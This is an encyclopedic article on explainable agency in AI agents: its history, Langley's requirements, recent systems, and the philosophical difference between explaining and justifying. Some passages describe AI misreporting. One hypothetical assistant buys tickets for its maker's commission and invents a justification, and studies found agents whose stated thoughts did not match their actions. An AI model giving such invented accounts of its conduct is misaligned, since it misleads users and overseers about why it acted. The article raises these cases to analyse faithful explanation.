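# Explainable agency: how an AI agent makes its actions understood, and why explaining is not justifying

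## Agents that act on their own, and the demand that they explain themselves

Explainable agency is the ability of an artificial agent to give the reasons for its activities when asked. An agent here is a computer system that pursues goals over time by deciding what to do, doing it, monitoring the results and changing course when events don't go as expected. Military robots, self-driving cars, computer game characters and software assistants can all be agents. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) gave this ability its name in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* and argued that people will not trust autonomous agents without it. A passenger may want to know why their car took an unfamiliar turn, and a commander may want to know why a robot dropped a high-priority goal to pursue another.

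Explainable agency is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the study of how to make AI systems understandable to the people who use them. It grew out of the medical advice programs of the 1970s and the combat simulations of the 1990s, which predate most current work in XAI.

### The taxi and the train

Suppose a person asks a software assistant to get them to a meeting by 10:00. The goal is the state that the assistant's actions should bring about, in this case the person being at the meeting by 10:00. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to the goal. The assistant finds a plan by search, which means trying possible sequences in its model of the situation before committing to one. It then executes the plan by carrying out those actions in the world.

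The person booked a taxi the night before. Shortly before nine, the assistant cancels it and buys a train ticket because it knows that a bridge on the taxi's route has closed. The person does not know about the closure.

Planning programs commonly compare plans by their cost. Each action has a cost, a number that measures something the user wants less of, such as time, money or risk. The cost of a plan π made up of actions a₁ to aₙ is the sum of the costs of its actions, c(π) = c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ). Suppose the cost is minutes of travel and the person leaves at 9:05. The taxi takes 30 minutes over the bridge, and the train takes 45, including walking. Both plans reach the goal, and the taxi's cost is 15 minutes lower. With the bridge closed, a detour makes the taxi ride 75 minutes, and it arrives at 10:20. The taxi is then no longer a solution, whatever its cost, and the train is the best plan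 left. But the person still believes that the bridge is open, and sees an assistant give up a booked 30-minute ride for a 45-minute one.

There are at least five things the person might now ask:

- "What did you do?" The assistant cancelled the taxi and bought a train ticket.
- "Why?" The bridge has closed, and the train arrives before 10:00.
- "Why not the taxi?" By the detour it would have arrived at 10:20.
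- "Was that right?" Perhaps. The person will be on time, but the assistant cancelled a booking without asking.
- "What will you do next?" It will watch for delays on the line and look for another route if the train runs late.

These questions draw on different material, even though one short message could answer most of them. A log of actions is enough to answer "What did you do?" To answer "Why?", the assistant has to pick out the fact that made the difference from everything it had on file, such as the weather, the fare and the rest of the day's calendar. "Why not the taxi?" is about a plan the assistant didn't carry out. If it stored only the plan it chose, it would have to work out the answer again, and the new reasoning might differ from the original. "What will you do next?" is about the rest of the plan and the conditions under which the assistant would abandon it.

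Unlike the other questions, "Was that right?" can't be settled by any record of the decision. The assistant could report its reasons with perfect accuracy and still have chosen badly, for instance if the person is on crutches and the station has no lift. Answering the question requires a justification, which is an account of why a decision was good or permissible. An explanation is an account of how and why the decision was actually made.

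### Explaining an activity and interpreting a prediction

Much of XAI concerns the narrower problem of explaining how one input led to one output. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) illustrates this with a program that labels a photograph "this is a cat", with a probability of 0.93. An explainable version adds that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws.

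In their edited collection *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Research and Practice*, Tulli and Aha (2024) separate explainable agency from this kind of work, which they call interpretable machine learning. Interpretable machine learning is about explaining a learned model and its decisions, typically to an expert in machine learning. Explainable agency is about explaining an agent's reasoning and behaviour to a wider audience, which includes the system's end users. The agent keeps records of its decisions, summarises what it did, and answers questions about particular choices. The two fields also need different tests, and Tulli and Aha think explanations from agents are best evaluated in studies with human subjects.

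The travel assistant shows why it matters what is being explained. It may well contain a learned model that predicts journey times, and an engineer may want to know why that model predicted 75 minutes for the detour. The explanation would involve input features, such as the hour and the traffic on nearby roads. That wouldn't help the person waiting on the pavement, for whom the prediction is only one factor in a choice between plans. That choice led the assistant to cancel the taxi and buy a train ticket, and the cancellation makes sense only together with the purchase. If the train then runs late and the assistant moves the meeting to 10:30, the reason for that step depends on all the earlier ones.

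Langley and colleagues wrote that giving such an account after a long activity "seems far more difficult than explaining individual choices as they arise", which a program that recommends films or books has to do. They measured nothing to support this, but it is plausible because each decision adds to what the agent must store, and somebody has to decide how much of it the listener needs.

### Programs that replayed their rules

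Users were asking computer programs for reasons well before there were agents. In the 1970s, a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, which advised physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them. It was an expert system, a program that reasons with if-then rules supplied by specialists. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by members of the project, says that MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, one of the developers, added a command that displayed the rule the program was trying, written in the programming language LISP. The group then saw that the same rule, translated into English, would partly explain to a physician why the program was asking a question. A 1973 essay by G. Anthony Gorry, who had worked on a program for kidney failure at MIT, gave the group another reason to develop explanations. Gorry held that a program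 for experts must explain its actions in terms a physician can understand, so that the physician can find and correct a faulty step. A later survey of 200 physicians supported this view, with good explanations first among their requirements for a program that gives clinical advice.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes the mature version. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY. The program then displayed the goal it was working on (finding the category of the organism), the conditions it had already established, and the rule that needed the missing answer. Typing WHY again moved up one level, to the reason for finding the category. Typing HOW moved down, to the grounds for a conclusion, which were sometimes just that the physician had supplied the fact in reply to question 11. MYCIN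 drew these answers from a "history tree", a record of each goal, the rules it tried for that goal, and the condition on which each unsuccessful rule failed. Because the tree included failures, MYCIN could also explain why it had *not* reached some conclusion, an early example of answering a question like "why not the taxi?".

In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), William Swartout identified a weakness in explaining a program's actions by replaying its rules. He worked with a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In the spring of 1979, he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask aloud whatever questions occurred to them, while he answered in its place. They asked how the program calculated things and what its terms meant. They also asked questions such as "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?",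 which the program could not answer. It could translate its code into English, stating for example that if the calcium in the blood is above 10, the reduction factor is set to 0.75. But the code did not include the medical reason for that step, which is that high calcium makes the heart more prone to the dangerous rhythms that digitalis can also cause. The programmer had used this fact to write the rule but left it out of the code because the program ran without it. Swartout compared this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder.

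A travel assistant with the rule "if the bridge is closed, take the train" would be in the same position. It could recite the rule but couldn't explain it in terms of detours or arrival times. Swartout had a second program write the dosage program from explicit medical facts and principles and record how each step followed from them. This kept the reasons, which a human programmer would not have written down, available for answering the user's questions.

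Swartout, Paris and Moore, in *Explanations in knowledge systems*, developed the approach into a general framework called Explainable Expert Systems, with funding from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, listed what such a system should provide. The first requirement is fidelity, meaning that the explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning. This rules out sentences that a programmer writes in advance, because they don't update when the program changes. Moore and Paris also wanted systems to take account of what the user already knows and to handle follow-up questions, because they had found that people seeking advice often don't understand the first answer. Swartout and Moore repeated the call for better explanations in 1993. By then the case against the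 plain replay was strong, but nearly all of it concerned programs that gave advice on one decision at a time.

### Agents that answered after the mission

Work on simulated soldiers extended explanation from systems that give advice to agents that act. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a system built for an artificial fighter pilot that flew missions in a battlefield simulation. Debrief let users question the artificial pilot as human pilots are questioned after each mission.

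During the mission, Debrief stored the pilot's situation at each important decision. When a user asked about one of them, such as the decision to start using weapons, Debrief restored the stored situation, disconnected the pilot from the simulation and reran the decision to check that it came out the same. Then it removed facts one at a time, rerunning the decision after each removal. If removing a fact changed the decision, Debrief included that fact in the explanation, along with the action the pilot would have taken instead. For the weapons decision, that action was to fly closer to the enemy aircraft. This explanation took seven reruns, two to establish that the enemy aircraft was relevant and five to find out which facts about it mattered.

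The same procedure works for the travel assistant. If the planner is run again without the bridge closure, it keeps the taxi, so the answer should include the closure and give the taxi as what the assistant would otherwise have done. If the planner is run without the weather forecast, it still buys the train ticket, so the answer should leave the weather out. Johnson's method could miss decisions that depended on the *absence* of some fact, unless the programmers had marked the absence explicitly.

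Debrief could describe or explain 66 types of event. Johnson showed it to fighter pilots of the US Naval Reserve, who found the explanations extremely helpful for checking the artificial pilot's behaviour. They also kept asking follow-up questions. When told that the artificial pilot fired because the rules of engagement allowed it, they wanted to know what made it believe that, so Johnson added a type of question about beliefs. The sessions were informal, took place during development and had no comparison group, so they are better evidence of what experts want to ask than of whether the explanations improve their performance.

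Ten years later van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, described a training game for US Army captains, each of whom commanded about 120 simulated soldiers. In the review after a mission, the captain could click on a soldier and choose from five questions about the platoon: its mission, the status of that mission, how the platoon was organised, how many soldiers it had, and how much ammunition. All five are versions of "what?". The system could report that a platoon was to secure a building's perimeter and then assault the building, but not why the perimeter came first, because the soldiers followed the sequence by rote, as in Swartout's baking powder example. Langley and colleagues later credited this system, along with Johnson's, with answers to "what if" questions, but van Lent and colleagues state that theirs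 ran no what-if simulations. They removed the questions about smaller units, partly because the answers exposed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine, which suggests that explanations can help developers find faults in an agent's behaviour.

McGuinness, Glass and colleagues (2007) later brought explanation to office software. *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants that Learn* describes their explanation system for CALO, a personal assistant program from the research institute SRI. CALO was designed to represent its own beliefs, goals and intentions. While CALO worked, the explanation system extracted this information, assembled it into a formal argument for the current task and translated the argument into a form users could read. Of these predecessors, it is the closest to the assistant with the train ticket.

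Machine learning then changed the problem, because rules and goals can be put into English but a neural network has no rules to translate. DARPA started a four-year programme on explainable AI in May 2017. Its specific focus was deep networks and machine learning, according to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the programme. Clancey, who had helped to write MYCIN's explanations four decades earlier, lists his work for the programme's group on the psychology of explanation in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*.

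The programme also makes Tulli and Aha's distinction less clear. It dealt with learned models, yet Gunning and Aha name the end user as its target and insist that explanations be judged by experiments on people, comparing those who receive full explanations with those who receive partial ones or none. Six of the eleven development teams worked on autonomous systems, with an operator who reviews a mission afterwards and decides what to delegate next time. Audience and method of evaluation therefore mark a difference of emphasis at most. The object of explanation provides a clearer distinction, because an account of an agent has to include its goals, its plan and what happened along the way, whichever parts of the agent were learned.

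In the year the programme began, Langley and colleagues noted that the older agents, Johnson's pilot and van Lent's platoons, mostly reacted to events using knowledge their programmers had given them. Neither had to explain a plan it had made itself, including options it had considered and rejected before acting. The travel assistant compares the detour with the train before it changes the booking, and a user who asks "why not the taxi?" is asking about that comparison, which they could not see.

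## What an agent needs in order to explain its own actions

To answer "why not the taxi?", the travel assistant needs a record of the comparison it made before it changed the booking. It also has to retrieve that record and put it in words the person understands. In 2017, Langley and colleagues set out a research programme based on needs like these. Their two-page paper defines a task, lists the abilities an agent needs to perform it, and names the parts that would provide them. The paper doesn't describe a working system, and Langley and colleagues knew of none that had all the abilities.

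### The task and the four abilities

The agent starts with a complex set of objectives that will take extended activity to achieve, and with background knowledge about the categories, relations and activities that matter for them. From these it must produce three things:

- records of the decisions it made while planning, acting and monitoring the results
- summary reports of its mental and physical activities, in terms people can follow
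- understandable answers to questions about specific choices and the reasons for them.

The paper's example is a robot that plans and carries out a military mission, then attends a debriefing where it gives a summary and a human supervisor questions it.

Langley and colleagues argued that this requires four abilities:

- The agent can explain the choices it made in planning. It can say which alternatives it considered, what it expected from each, and why it preferred the one it chose.
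- It can report the actions it carried out, in more or less detail as appropriate, and relate them to its inferences, goals and plans.
- It can explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted. On request, it gives its reasons, proposes courses of action that seem better in hindsight, and discusses what it would have done in other situations.
- It can communicate all of this in human concepts, meaning beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

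The requirement about human concepts applies only to what the agent tells people. A route planner may store the bridge as a link between two numbered points, and the closure as an infinite weight on that link. The assistant still meets the requirement if it tells the person that the bridge has closed.

An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) notes that Johnson's pilot and van Lent's platoons could link their actions to objectives but "did not state why some activities were preferable to others".

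### From a stored record to an answer

The 2017 paper names three elements that would provide the four abilities. The first is a way of representing content that supports explanation, including the options that come up during search and the criteria for choosing among them. The second is an episodic memory, which records the states, actions and values the agent considered while planning, what happened when it acted, and the unexpected events that made it revise the plan. The third is a way to retrieve content from that memory by asking questions in at least a restricted form of ordinary language. Langley and colleagues compare the memory to the "think-aloud protocols" that the psychologists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon collected from people solving problems, except that the agent stores its protocol until somebody asks about it.

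Langley (2019) divides the work of explaining into four steps. The agent generates material for explanations whenever it weighs alternatives. It then indexes and stores that material. When asked a question, it turns the question into cues and retrieves the matching entries. Finally, it communicates the relevant parts, with no more detail than the reasons require.

The travel assistant's memory might contain these entries:

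| Time | Event | Options and predicted arrival | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:00, the evening before | The person asks to be at the meeting by 10:00 | Taxi over the bridge, 9:35; train, 9:50 | Book the taxi: both arrive on time, and the taxi takes 15 minutes less |
| 8:50 | A traffic service reports that the bridge has closed | Taxi by the detour, 10:20; train, 9:50 | Cancel the taxi and buy a train ticket: only the train arrives by 10:00 |
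| 8:52 | Both companies confirm | None | Keep the plan and watch for delays on the line |

The assistant chose by cost at 21:00 and by its goal at 8:50. Langley discusses encoding an agent's objectives as goals, which give a chain of actions an explicit end point, and as numeric functions, which show how a plan handles trade-offs. The assistant has to store both to explain why it preferred the taxi one day and gave it up the next.

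Suppose the person now asks, "Why not the taxi?" The word "taxi" matches entries from the evening and the morning, but the person is asking why the assistant turned the taxi down, so the assistant needs the 8:50 entry. It finds there that the bridge has closed and that the taxi would have arrived at 10:20 by the detour. The arrival time is available only because the planner worked out the detour before discarding the taxi.

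"What if the bridge had been open?" is harder to answer, because no entry describes that situation at 8:50. The evening's entry suggests that the assistant would have kept the taxi, but traffic may have changed overnight. It is safer to use Johnson's method and rerun the planner on the situation stored at 8:50, but with the bridge open. If the taxi still arrives at 9:35, the answer is that the assistant would have kept the booking. For this to work, the memory must hold the whole situation as well as the decision, and the planner must make the same choice whenever it gets the same input, which many agents built on language models don't do.

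### Clarity, trust and prediction

An agent could have all four abilities and still explain itself badly, so Langley and colleagues also proposed tests. People would rate how clear and suitable its answers are, and how much they trust the agent. A more objective test is whether people who have questioned the agent can predict what it will do in new situations.

These tests can give different results. If the assistant answers "the train was the better choice today", the person may find the answer clear but still be unable to predict what it will book once the bridge reopens. A full account of fares, forecasts and arrival times would help with prediction but might be rated unclear. Trust is even harder to use as a test, because a good explanation of a bad decision should lower it. For example, if the assistant reveals that it never checked whether the station has a lift, a passenger on crutches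 should trust it less.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, found disagreements of this sort in an experiment. BDI agents are programs organised around beliefs, desires and intentions. Winikoff's method explains their actions using a tree with the goal at the top, the ways of achieving it below, and single actions at the bottom. In the paper's example, an agent wants coffee and can get it from the kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card. If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card, the full answer has six parts, including that the colleague was out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If they ask why it fetched its own card *instead of borrowing one*, the answer is just that it had a card and prefers to use its own. The method produces this shorter, contrastive answer by dropping the reasons that don't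 bear on the choice between the two actions.

Winikoff then analysed responses from 104 people who had read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three situations each. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones, and a third got none. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, by roughly half a point on a five-point scale. But when people compared the two kinds directly, they preferred the contrastive version in two situations, the full version in two others, and neither clearly in the remaining two. In two situations, people given no explanation were more confident that the system had done the right thing than people given the full one. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off.

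Even measuring trust was difficult, and Winikoff excluded 27 people because their answers to a single question about trust didn't fit their answers to a longer questionnaire. Participants also rated their own understanding instead of predicting what the robot or the drone would do next. Self-rating is a weaker test because people can wrongly believe they understand a system. The programme of a 2019 workshop on explainable planning at ICAPS, a conference on automated planning, lists users' satisfaction, their understanding, the appropriateness of their trust, and the joint performance of the person and the system as separate things to measure. Winikoff's results support measuring them separately.

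### Robots built to the requirements

Members of the 2017 group have also worked on individual parts of such an agent. Choi and a colleague gave the agent architecture ICARUS an episodic memory that stores, organises, and retrieves traces of past events. In *Integrating Plan Generation, Execution, and Monitoring for Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley presented PUG, an architecture that plans, acts, and replans when it detects an anomaly. Langley had not yet added explanation but planned to.

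*Integrated Knowledge-based Reasoning and Data-driven Learning for Explainable Agency in Robotics* (Sridharan, 2023) came closest to the original specification. Sridharan, another of the 2017 authors, built a robot that rearranges objects on a table and answers questions about what it did. It plans by logical reasoning and uses neural networks for some judgements about what it sees. When someone asks why it picked up the blue block, the program searches for a rule that would have prevented one of the robot's later actions. The orange block was under the blue one, and the robot can't pick up an object that is under another, so it answers that it had to pick up the orange block. To explain why it did *not* do something, it looks for a rule that prevented the action. For example, it didn't put the blue block on the tennis ball because the ball has an irregular surface.

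Sridharan tested the robot on 800 questions about real scenes and compared the facts in its answers with those in answers the designer had written. For "why" questions, 95% of the facts it gave were correct. That fell to 76% for a version that lacked some rules about how objects behave and couldn't learn them, so a good memory doesn't make up for poor knowledge of the world. Sridharan ran no study with human listeners. The method can answer a "why not" question when the alternative was impossible, but not when it was possible and merely worse, as the train was on the evening the assistant booked the taxi.

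*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes a program for robots that follow a behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions and actions that the robot checks in a fixed order. The program saves snapshots of the robot's situation and builds a model of what causes what. It then answers questions of the form why(A, B), meaning "why A and not B?". Each answer is a pair ⟨R, C⟩, where R contains facts that explain A and C contains matching counterfactuals (J, K): if J had been true, K would have followed, and K implies B. In the taxi case, A is taking the train, B is keeping the taxi, R is that the bridge was closed, and J is that the bridge was open. A single answer therefore covers both "why not the taxi?" and "what if the bridge had been open?".

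To test the program, Love and colleagues changed one variable, waited for the robot's behaviour to diverge, and asked the program why. Its explanations included the changed variable in all 687 such cases with randomly generated behaviour trees, and in all 196 with a simulated robot that runs memory exercises. This is strong evidence that the program finds true causes, but weaker evidence that a person would learn the cause, because in the memory exercise the program returned nearly ten explanations per question on average and up to 37. The method also assumes that the robot and its surroundings are fully deterministic. A behaviour tree is a structure the robot follows, so the robot has no plans of its own to explain.

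*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) explicitly followed Langley's four steps. A robot and a person inspected trays of computer drives together 18 times. The system calculated each run's duration, number of tasks and cost, stored the comparisons in an episodic memory, and retrieved them at three levels of detail. A language model then reworded the result, cutting the average text at the fullest level from about 1,789 words to 132.

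The researchers checked whether the meaning was preserved by comparing word counts in the two texts, and did not ask people to rate the explanations. A word count ignores order, so a text that swapped the faster run with the slower one would score about the same. The explanations also compare only runs that took place, so they don't cover options the robot considered and rejected. They suit a question like "what was different this time?", which *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) recommends that people be able to put to an agent's memory.

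### During the mission, and at the level of the plan

Langley and colleagues chose to focus on agents that carry out their instructions with little interaction and explain themselves afterwards. Later work has dropped this restriction. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, allow for explanations before, during and after a task. Before it picks up a mug, Sridharan's robot can explain why it plans to do so, and Love and colleagues' program never took longer than 1.3 seconds to answer. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) includes an explainer that handles questions about future action or inaction and can give a shorter answer when time is limited.

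In the travel assistant example, the person can still object to the train at 8:55, but by 11:00 it is too late to change it. The assistant can use the same record to explain itself at either time, but at 8:55 it also needs its current plan and has less time to answer.

Langley also predicted that people would find explanations in terms of plans more familiar and easier to understand than explanations of single actions, but offered no experiment to support this. Some planners break tasks into subtasks, so an agent using one could explain its actions at whatever level of detail the listener wants. Baier, Keane and colleagues argue that explaining a sequence of decisions raises problems that explaining a single decision doesn't, but this doesn't show which kind of explanation people understand better.

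The best argument for the prediction is that many actions only make sense as preparation. Without the orange block, there is no reason to pick up the blue one. But the full explanations in Winikoff's study contained more of the plan than the contrastive ones and led to less trust. So the prediction is plausible for preparatory steps, but it is not a reason to recite the whole plan.

### Opaque policies and execution records

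Langley's most restrictive claim is that "opaque policies induced from large training sets will not suffice". A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, and nobody can simply read that rule off a neural network. Langley required an agent to give the real reasons for its choices, not a plausible story composed afterwards. But an agent could pass the tests proposed in 2017 without meeting this standard, because they all measure the listener's response. An opaque agent that told fluent, plausible stories could score well on clarity and trust, and people could also learn to predict its behaviour if it were regular enough.

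Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes a method that explains opaque agents from the outside. It starts from observations of, say, a self-driving car, and estimates how likely the car is to take action a in state s and end up in state s′:

P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

The researcher then proposes a desire, such as letting a pedestrian cross, and adds up the probabilities of all the paths from the present state that fulfil it. If the total is high, the method attributes the corresponding intention to the car. The resulting explanation can be that the car stopped because it intended to avoid a collision. Montese points out that a high total may mean that the car favours the outcome, or only that the outcome is easy to reach from where the car is. The method also can't yet handle several intentions at once. It may well help people predict what the car will do,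 but it falls short of what Langley asked for, because the researcher supplies the desires and the method doesn't retrieve any decision.

The claim is too strong if it rules out every agent with an opaque part. Sridharan's robot uses neural networks to help judge whether objects are stable or hidden from view, and it still explains its plans. Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explaining*, see no point in asking a robot for the details of its arm movements. An agent needs a record only from the part that made the choice someone asks about.

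Agents built on language models are a test of this, because the model is opaque but does much of its work through written plans and calls to other programs. In *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026), such agents propose ways to restore electricity after a failure. The system evaluates the candidate plans by fixed rules and stores the results. After it selects a plan, another language model uses those results to explain the choice, including why the system rejected the alternatives. The stored results are very close to a stored answer to "why not the taxi?", but they don't show why the model proposed those candidates and no others.

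Even with a good record, the final step of turning it into words can go wrong. Love and colleagues gave two fairly small language models the same information their own program used. Depending on the model and the instructions, the answers included the true cause in only 6% to 53% of cases, and the smaller model regularly cited variables that didn't exist. Larger models may well do better.

Ordinary execution records often lack the reasons for an agent's actions. According to *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), conventional records show that one task used another's output but not why the work took that path. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a format that adds the agent's intent, observation and inference at every step, and keeps each version of the plan with the reason for revising it. *Atlas* (2026) displays a long run as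 a tree of paths the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, with a reason for each path it ruled out. Outcomes can't replace such records. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) analyzed 143,209 runs and found that coding agents with nearly identical results can work in consistently different ways.

A stated reason in a record still needs checking. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites a study of three coding agents in which the stated thought didn't match the next action in 0.5% to 4.8% of steps, and these mismatches were strongly associated with failure. Even a thought that matches the action may not be a faithful account of the decision. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish what influenced a decision from what supports it. If the assistant had cancelled the taxi because of a false report about the bridge, the report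 would explain the cancellation without supporting it. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on agent records, and none of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the whole chain from evidence to action.

### The abilities still missing

Builders have come closest to giving agents the ability to report their actions at several levels of detail. An agent can also explain the choices it made in planning if it records its options and how it evaluated them, as the electricity system does. Most of these systems produce readable English, but apart from Winikoff's study there is little evidence from listeners that it matches the concepts people use. None of the systems combines all four abilities.

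Explaining departures from the plan is the least developed ability. Sridharan's robot replans when something goes wrong, but none of the four types of question in its evaluation is about a change of plan. Vispute and Kadam's format would store the reason for a change, which is a start. Explaining whether another choice would have been better in hindsight is harder still. Suppose the train breaks down and the person arrives at 10:30. To say whether the taxi would have been better, the assistant has to find out how traffic on the detour actually moved that morning and estimate how long the taxi would have taken, because its record from 8:50 contains only a forecast.

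## Why explaining an action differs from justifying it

Suppose the train breaks down, and the assistant later learns that the detour was so quiet that the taxi would have arrived at 9:55. The person would have been better off in the taxi, and that can affect whether cancelling it was a good decision. But the assistant's explanation of why it cancelled the taxi is as accurate as before, because it based its choice on the forecasts it had at 8:50.

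### Reasons that favour, motivate and explain

Philosophers of action deal with this difference by separating kinds of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), which Alvarez and Way revised in 2024, distinguishes three:

- A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action.
- A motivating reason is what the one who acts takes to count in favour of the action, and acts on.
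- An explanatory reason is a fact that explains why someone acted, whether or not it favoured the action or motivated them.

The same fact can be both a normative reason and a motivating reason. If a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity, that is a normative reason for a Chancellor (the British finance minister) to introduce it, and it may also be her motivating reason. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The effect on obesity would still favour the tax, but it wouldn't be why she introduced it.

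Othello's murder of his wife Desdemona shows why explanatory reasons need a category of their own. Iago tricks Othello into believing that she has been unfaithful. She hasn't, and infidelity could hardly justify murder anyway, so there is no normative reason for the killing. Othello's motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, because that is what he has in mind when he decides to kill her. The explanatory reason is that he *believes* she has been unfaithful, which is a fact about him rather than her.

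If the traffic service had made a mistake and the bridge was open, the assistant would be in Othello's position. Nothing would have favoured cancelling the taxi. The motivating reason would be a closure that never happened, and the explanatory reason would be the false report. If the assistant answered "because the bridge is closed", it would misinform the person. The answer "because a traffic service reported at 8:50 that the bridge had closed" is true whether or not the bridge was closed, and from it the person can work out where to look for the mistake.

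It is debatable whether software can regard anything as favouring an action. The encyclopedia adapts a case from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which someone turns on a radio out of a brute disposition, without seeing anything in favour of doing so. The disposition explains the action, but the person doesn't seem to be acting for a reason. A planner that picks the train by comparing arrival times at least has something that functions as a motivating reason. A neural network that goes straight from a situation to an action may be more like the person with the radio, in that an engineer could investigate what caused the action but the network might have no reasons to report.

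Normative reasons can also conflict. The train's punctuality is a reason to choose it, but if the passenger is on crutches, a station without a lift is a reason not to. To justify buying the ticket, the assistant has to show that the reasons against it don't outweigh the reasons for it.

Philosophers disagree about whether facts that nobody could have known affect whether an action is justified. Judith Thomson imagines that, by a freak coincidence, flipping your light switch will badly burn your neighbour. Many people find it hard to accept that you therefore ought not to flip it, and some philosophers count only the facts you could have known. On that view, the assistant was justified in cancelling the taxi, whatever the traffic did later, but it wasn't if all the facts count. The assistant can say both that the train was the best choice given the forecast and that it turned out worse than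 the taxi would have been.

### How each can fail without the other

Many AI researchers use a definition from a 2017 survey by Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton, in which a justification explains what makes a decision good, whether or not it also describes how the decision came about. Miller (2018) adopted it in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of what philosophy and psychology can teach the field. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, quote the definition as typical, but add that AI researchers haven't converged on definitions of "explanation" and "justification".

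A rationalisation is a plausible reason that someone makes up after the act. Because that reason did not produce the act, it always fails as an explanation, but it may still be a good justification.

Biran and Cotton define a justification as something that *explains*, which can be confusing. Knoks and Slavkovik help clarify this by describing normative explanations, which answer questions about why something is right, good or required. In this broad sense, answers to "Why did the assistant cancel the taxi?" and "Why was cancelling the taxi right?" are both explanations, but of different facts. In the narrower sense used here, only an answer to the first question explains the decision.

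The argument for keeping explanation and justification apart can now be set out in steps:

1. An explanation of a decision succeeds only if it is true to how the decision came about.
2. A justification of a decision succeeds only if it shows that the decision was good, or at least permissible.
3. A bad decision can have a true account of how it came about. A good decision can have a sound defence that misstates how it came about.
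4. So an explanation can succeed where a justification fails, and a justification can succeed where an explanation fails.
5. Therefore, explaining a decision is not the same as justifying it.

The first two premises are nearly definitions, so the argument depends mainly on the third. Four versions of the travel example test it by combining a good or bad choice with a true or invented account. The bridge really has closed in all four. In the versions with a bad choice, the person is on crutches and the station has no lift. The assistant compared arrival times in the versions with a true account, but in those with an invented one it never looked at the traffic report and bought the train ticket because its maker earns a commission on train tickets.

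| Version | What the assistant tells the person | As an explanation | As a justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good choice, true account | "The bridge has closed. The taxi would arrive at 10:20 and the train at 9:50." | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Bad choice, true account | "I compared arrival times. I didn't check whether the station has a lift." | Succeeds | Fails |
| Good choice, invented account | "The bridge has closed. The taxi would arrive at 10:20 and the train at 9:50." | Fails | Succeeds |
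| Bad choice, invented account | "I checked the station, and it has a lift." | Fails | Fails |

The bad choice with a true account and the good choice with an invented one each support one half of premise 3. The true account of the bad choice is also useful because it shows the person exactly what to fix: the assistant should check for lifts next time.

The two assistants that chose well give the same answer, word for word, so nobody could tell from it which one was reporting its real reasons. Johnson's method of rerunning a decision with one fact removed would reveal the difference. Without the bridge closure, the honest assistant would keep the taxi, while the other would still buy a train ticket. The same will happen when the bridge reopens, and a passenger who believed the invented account will be surprised to find their taxi cancelled again.

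The invented account may not justify anything. Knoks and Slavkovik describe someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes. Giving the money may be right, but this donor hasn't "got things right" in responding to the situation, whereas someone who gives because people are dying has. Similarly, the train was the right choice, but an assistant that buys the ticket for the commission isn't serving its passenger well. Justifying the agent's conduct, unlike justifying the action alone, requires looking at how the decision came about, because the agent's motives are part of what is being judged.

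This weakens the second half of premise 3, which holds only for actions, but doesn't affect the first half. A true account of the missing lift check justifies neither the ticket nor how the assistant chose it, which is enough to show that explaining isn't justifying.

### Five objections

Some philosophers hold that giving a person's reasons for an act shows what seemed good about it to them. Donald Davidson wrote that when someone acts for a reason, there was "from the agent's point of view" something to be said for the action. If so, every explanation by motivating reasons contains a partial justification. This view, known as the guise of reasons, has well-known apparent counterexamples, such as people who smash an "uncooperative" appliance in anger and see nothing good in doing so. But even if the view is true, such explanations show only what *seemed* good to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia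 of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2009) gives the example of Galahad, who sticks pins in a Paraguayan flag because he hates Paraguayans and superstitiously believes that this will destroy them. His reasons explain what he is doing without justifying any of it.

The objection is partly right about planning agents. A faithful explanation of the assistant's choice includes the standard it used, arrival before 10:00. The person can then reject the standard as well as the choice, perhaps because they would rather be late than climb three flights of stairs.

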